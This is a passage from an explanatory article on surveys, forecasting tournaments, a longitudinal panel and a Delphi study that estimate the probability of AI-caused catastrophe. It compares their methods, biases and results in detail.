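Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% called this "very plausible" and 33.3% "somewhat plausible". People attach different probabilities to such phrases, so these results can't be soundly compared with those of the other surveys.

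| Survey | Respondents | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | About 170 people from four groups | 100% divided among five outcomes |
| AI Impacts, 2016–2024 | 352 to 2,778 published AI researchers | 100% divided among five outcomes; free numeric answers from 2022 |
| Bensinger | 44 people working on AI risk | Free numeric answers |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 75 safety and governance researchers | Probabilities for several scenarios |
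| Cybernews | 103 AI researchers | Verbal phrases |

None of these five used bands. The Chalmers professors' "60–80%" matches a band on the example scale, but it could equally be the range of three separate figures. Bands seem to be rare in surveys of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares used a banded version of the AI Impacts question, but with a public audience.

In November 2026, Kauk gave 241 language models the general version of the question, word for word, and asked for a probability and a 90% interval. The median was 10%, the same as the researchers' in 2024. But the middle 90% of the models' answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, so they reproduced almost none of the researchers' disagreement. The models' explanations mentioned experts, polls, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of cases. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo published figures, so they can't serve as independent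 support for the surveys.

### Who replies

The most common objection to the AI Impacts surveys is their low response rate. In the 2024 survey, about 760 respondents gave catastrophe a probability of 10% or more, which is less than 4% of the researchers invited. The share among everyone invited could be as low as that or far higher, because nobody knows what the people who did not reply would have said.

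AI Impacts answers that its response rates are normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that the organisers did a competent job, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

The survey's other evidence is better. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". The organisers also looked separately at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people had little reason to take part out of concern about AI risk, and their median was also 5%, so worried activists are very unlikely to have produced the result.

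The groups that responded less often differed in their expectations. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

This evidence does not rule out a milder bias, in which sceptics are more likely to ignore the invitation. If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%, and the true median would be below 10%. Removing the concern would take a much stronger bias. If a quarter of the sample answered 1% or less, the true median would fall to 1% only if such researchers were a third as likely to reply as everyone else.

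Researchers at the leading AI companies, whose views are among those that matter most, are probably also under-represented in the sample. Portfolio reports that the organisers think so because those companies now publish less at the venues that supply the invitation list. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used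 to estimate what proportion are.

### What the answers mean

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticised the 2023 survey for asking many of its questions from the perspective of existential risk. He also objected that some questions assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, which many researchers doubt.

The second objection applies to the question with five kinds of impact. A researcher who thinks there is a 60% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad result if they do, puts the probability of disaster by that route at only 3%. But the objection does not apply to the three versions of the extinction question, because they don't assume that such machines will exist.

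In reply to the broader complaint about perspective, AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers would show whether the order of the questions affected them.

Partition dependence could also have raised low answers, and it should raise them more on a yes-or-no question than on one with five categories. But in 2022 and 2023, the five-category question and the general yes-or-no version both had a median of 5%. That is some evidence against a large effect, although heaping could hide a difference of a few points.

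The organisers admit that their definition of catastrophe is vague. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean anything from enslavement by machines to a comfortable life in which people no longer make the important decisions. The organisers chose the broad wording because they cared about any outcome that would effectively end humanity's future, but they noticed that several respondents wrote about harms other than extinction. It is therefore wrong to report the median as the "risk of extinction". A follow-up question could fix this by asking respondents what share of their probability is for literal extinction.

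A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry more about problems that are already here. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio describes another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. Researchers who see a risk also disagree about what to do. Asked in the 2024 survey which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace.

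Another criticism is that percentages pull answers into the range from 1% to 99%, so that people who type 5% may mean something far smaller. The main evidence is the public survey in which estimates of extinction fell several hundred thousand-fold once people saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this explains its results:

- Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would type 0% or 1%, not 5%.
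- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to read those answers as failed attempts to express a tiny number.
- People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers than people who had not.
- Only one study has found such an extreme effect, and the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the public's median for human extinction was also 5% before it fell sharply. The third reason is stronger, though people who already think the risk is high may be more likely to spend time on the subject. The organisers could settle much of the argument in the next survey by giving a few hundred researchers the odds format, half with examples and half without. They already assign different versions of the question at random.

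Some critics go further and say that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers. AI Impacts largely accepts that the numbers are rough guesses and does not claim that they are reliable forecasts. It argues that people used to say nobody working on AI was worried about extinction, and that the surveys show this is false. This argument requires only that researchers reported their views honestly. Using 5% or 10% as the actual risk in a policy calculation would also require evidence that researchers are good at judging such risks, which these surveys did not collect.

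## Panels and Delphi studies on catastrophic AI risk

Researchers can collect some of that evidence by questioning the same people more than once, asking for their reasons, and scoring their forecasts of events that happen in the meantime. Three projects on AI risk have done at least part of this: a forecasting tournament in 2022, a monthly panel that began in 2025, and a Delphi study later that year. Their headline estimates range from below 0.1% to above 20%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the projects counted as a catastrophe.

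### A tournament designed to change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the institute describe a four-stage process in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters had incentives to be persuasive as well as accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams from their own group, and later joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. For questions about the distant future, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

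The institute tested whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and on AI they mostly couldn't. After months of discussion, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The gap between the two groups' medians, 3% and 0.38%, probably arose because they gave different weight to arguments that both had heard. If one side had simply lacked facts, a long exchange of reasons should have narrowed the gap. An organiser in this position should publish both medians, because any combined figure depends on the method. The ordinary average is 1.7%, and the geometric mean is 1.1%.

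A smaller project later focused on the disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people in two camps. The "concerned" camp, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" camp, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap shows how much informed people can disagree rather than the usual difference between experts and superforecasters.

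### Who was right about AI progress?

The tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. Resolved questions like these are scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

Four of the 38 questions concerned what AI systems would achieve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

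| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the four ratios of expert to superforecaster probabilities shows how strongly the results favour the experts:

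(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models probably drove all four. If together they carry only as much information as one typical question, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

Suppose a reader initially trusts the two groups equally and assumes that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting extinction. The reader's average of the two medians would rise from 1.7% to 2.3% with the 3-to-1 ratio, or to almost 3% with the 65-to-1 ratio. Even under this generous assumption, the resolved questions can't raise the estimate above the experts' own median.

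The climate questions give a reason to doubt the assumption. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were further off. The experts may simply expect technology to progress faster than superforecasters do, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

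On the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

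The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates deserve more trust. It found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks, and none was statistically significant.

The test could have missed a modest link between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, a correlation would have needed to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck in the accuracy scores makes any real link look weaker. The resolved questions also covered many subjects, so they were a poor test of whether people who understand AI progress give higher or lower risks. The results don't show that the more accurate forecasters thought extinction was likely, or that they thought it was unlikely.

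The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would be another large surprise for both groups.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project follows a panel for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It began in June 2025, and its method appears in detail in a working paper by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In the first three surveys, 339 experts completed at least one:

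- 119 specialists in AI policy
- 76 computer scientists
- 76 people working in the AI industry
- 68 economists

The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

The institute runs a survey, called a wave, roughly every month, and each has five or six questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year. In the early waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so their answers probably reflect more thought than answers to a typical online questionnaire.

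Panellists type a probability for yes-or-no events. For quantities, they usually give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which show how unsure each panellist is and how much the panellists disagree. Across the questions that allowed the comparison, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement for the other 51%. A chart showing only the spread of experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

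The institute writes detailed rules for deciding each outcome and awards prizes for accuracy. It also awards prizes for the best written reasons, chosen by human and AI judges, and keeps the judging criteria secret so that people can't tailor their writing to fit them.

Some questions use the panel's own later opinions as the correct answer, which can cause confusion. In the first wave, panellists forecast whether the panel itself would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the first version of the report described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute revised the wording after readers objected.

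An invented panellist shows why the two differ. She thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. If the score uses squared error, her best forecast of the panel's share is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%

If the score uses the absolute error, her best answer is 15%, which differs from her own probability of 20%. An organiser who wants people's beliefs about an event should ask about the event, even if they also need a question that can be resolved using the panel's answers.

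### Who stays on the panel

The sample overrepresents people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. They made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who replied to the first wave. Employees of the leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers from the first three waves to match the people invited, and this did not substantially change the results. But those waves covered topics such as scientific discovery and the adoption of AI, and ties to effective altruism might matter more for questions about catastrophe.

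The number of experts who completed the panel's surveys also fell, by 23% from the first wave to the second and by only 4% from the second to the third. This suggests that many people dropped out after trying the panel once, and that those who stayed for a second survey were more committed.

Most waves of the panel use new questions, so it has so far produced little evidence of how opinions change. The eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

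### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe

In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, about 800 million people, by the end of that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities under slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best people across mental and physical tasks.

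| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are conditional on the pace of AI progress, so 10% is not the panel's overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose an expert agrees with the two medians for 2100, 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress. If she treats every other case as slow, her overall probability is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

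Comparing the forecasts for 2030 and 2100 also shows when experts expect the danger. With rapid progress, a 1% chance by 2030 would grow to about 15% by 2100 if the yearly risk stayed the same, but the median expert gave 10%. With slow progress, 0.08% would grow to about 1.3%, and the median was 2%. So experts seem to expect more of the risk to come early if AI improves quickly, and later if it doesn't. But the 2030 figures are so small that slightly different rounding could reverse this pattern.

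In the same wave, experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, their median estimate was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of their own total to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

Another question concerned a much less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given AI extinction a far lower probability than experts did, but they expect serious harm from AI at least as much as experts do. The two groups seem to disagree about how far the harm would go. In their written reasons, some panellists argued that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before any event could kill a tenth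 of humanity.

The catastrophe forecasts have no calibration check yet, but some of the panel's other questions will resolve within a few years. Those questions will only be useful if their resolution rules are exact. For example, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. With looser wording, the question would have resolved at once, and a scorer would have had to decide afterwards what the experts had meant.

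### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland instead asked about many specific risks over a short period (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They recruited 272 experts through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

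The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories, from discrimination to weapons. Each expert rated only the categories they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Because these levels divide the amount of harm, they are outcome ranges rather than probability bands.

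| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

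The full scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. "Global democratic collapse" counted as catastrophic even if nobody died.

In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and they could revise their own answers. The form already contained their previous answers, which saved time but made leaving them unchanged the easiest choice. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that an expert reconsidered it and stood by it.

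Experts answered under two assumptions. "Business as usual" meant no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" meant cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by September 2030 for the five risks that experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
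| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimated probability of at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The intervals describe only sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if every expert shared the same bias.

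These probabilities can't be added together. The risks overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either of the first two rows. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they note that catastrophes from different risks are likely to be correlated.

### Did the five levels shape the answers?

Someone with no information who divides 100 points evenly among five levels gives each 20%. The two highest averages are close to this, and even with mitigations the lowest is at least 5%. We would expect this pattern from partition dependence, the tendency towards an even split, but the study did not test for it, and real beliefs could produce the same pattern.

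Correcting for partition dependence gives a rough idea of the beliefs behind these averages. In the correction, *λ* is the weight that people put on the even split.

| Average answer | Belief if *λ* = 0.1 | If *λ* = 0.2 | If *λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 22.1% |
| 12.8% | 12.0% | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| 7% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% |

An even split over all five levels can't explain the highest figure, because it would slightly lower a belief above 20%. It has a larger effect on the claim that 18 risks reach 10%. If its weight *λ* were 0.3, an average belief of 5.7% would produce an answer of 10%. The weight can't be much higher, because above 0.35 the even split alone would contribute more than the 7% that experts gave to competition with mitigations.

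The effect could be stronger if experts ignored some levels. Fraud already causes losses in the billions, so an expert on fraud might rule out the two lowest levels. An expert who then split the points evenly among the other three would give "catastrophic" 33%.

Strong disagreement can also make an average look like an even split. If 80 experts gave a catastrophe a 5% probability and 20 gave it 87%, the average would be 21.4%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They published their data, so other researchers could count how many experts gave exactly 20% to each level.

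### What the Delphi researchers say about their own numbers

Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as a summary of expert belief, not as "calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose specialists in AI risk instead of people with a record of accurate forecasting, and they accept that this may have made the probabilities less well calibrated. The published method includes no test questions to check calibration. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and those who rate only their own speciality may be even more worried.

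The scale of harm has problems too. A loss of $50 billion is neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". This gap appeared when the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot. They had realised that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They also admit that the different kinds of harm at one level may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

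It is also unclear whether a catastrophe had to be a single event. In 2025, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion in five years. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, but an expert who added up damage over the whole period could reach the catastrophic level without imagining a sudden disaster.

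News coverage omitted some of these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The one-in-five figures also include financial losses and political collapse, and the study can't show how much of the probability was for mass deaths.

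The researchers argue that many risk-management frameworks, including guidelines for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Engineers can use records of past dam failures to estimate such risks, but no comparable record supports most of these 24 estimates. The study is good evidence that specialists worry about a wide range of harms, though it can't establish that the risks exceed a limit meant for better-tested probabilities.

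### Why the three sets of numbers differ

| | Tournament, 2022 | Panel, ninth wave, 2026 | Delphi study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI causes human extinction | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | Catastrophic harm from one of 24 risks |
| Horizon | 2100 | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | September 2030 |
| Format | Free numeric answer | Free numeric answer, assuming slow or rapid progress | 100 points divided among five outcome ranges |
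| Summary | Median | Median | Mean |
| Result | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Experts 0.08–1% by 2030, 2–10% by 2100 | 21.5% for the highest risk |
| Check | 38 resolved questions, four on AI progress | Near-term questions still to resolve | None |

Different definitions of catastrophe probably explain most of the gap between the Delphi study and the other two. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament participants put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, but that the tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study set it at 1 million. The panel used nearly the same threshold as the tournament, and its medians for 2030 were similarly low, at 0.08% and 1%.

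The same experts can give very different probabilities depending on how a disaster is defined. Asked about smaller disasters, the panel gave a 62% chance to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 and, if one occurs, about a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. That is at least 16 times the panel's estimate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, and not far below the Delphi study's highest figures.

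However, the Delphi study's 21.5% was for a single category of risk, and for an outcome with far more deaths than the panel's question required. Other differences must therefore have raised the Delphi figures as well. The Delphi study's definition included political and social harms, and perhaps losses that build up over several years. The study also reported means, which a few high answers can raise a lot. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median. The Delphi study's five outcome ranges may have raised the lower figures, and its experts' specialities may have raised all the figures.

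The Delphi study's short horizon makes the gap between its numbers and the panel's harder to explain. The median panellist's probability rises 10-fold between 2030 and 2100 with rapid progress, and 25-fold with slow progress, so the Delphi study would probably have produced even higher numbers if it had asked about 2100.

The tournament and the panel both asked about 2100, but the tournament's 3% was for extinction, which is less likely than the loss of a tenth of humanity that the panel asked about. The panel's 2% and 10% also assume a particular rate of progress by 2030, and four years passed between the two studies. So the figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022.

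A weakness of all three projects is that they collected their main estimates as percentages. When members of the public switched to odds and saw examples of rare events, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. Experts may be much less sensitive to the format, and the panel's 0.08% shows that some of them will use decimals. But none of these comparisons shows what the same experts would have answered in odds.

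The institute could measure several of these effects by randomly assigning members of its existing panel to different versions of the catastrophe question. One group would answer the current version, a second would answer in odds, and a third would divide 100 points among the Delphi study's five levels, with the top level redefined as the death of more than 10% of people. Everyone would be judging the same catastrophe over the same period, so any large difference between the groups would come from the format.
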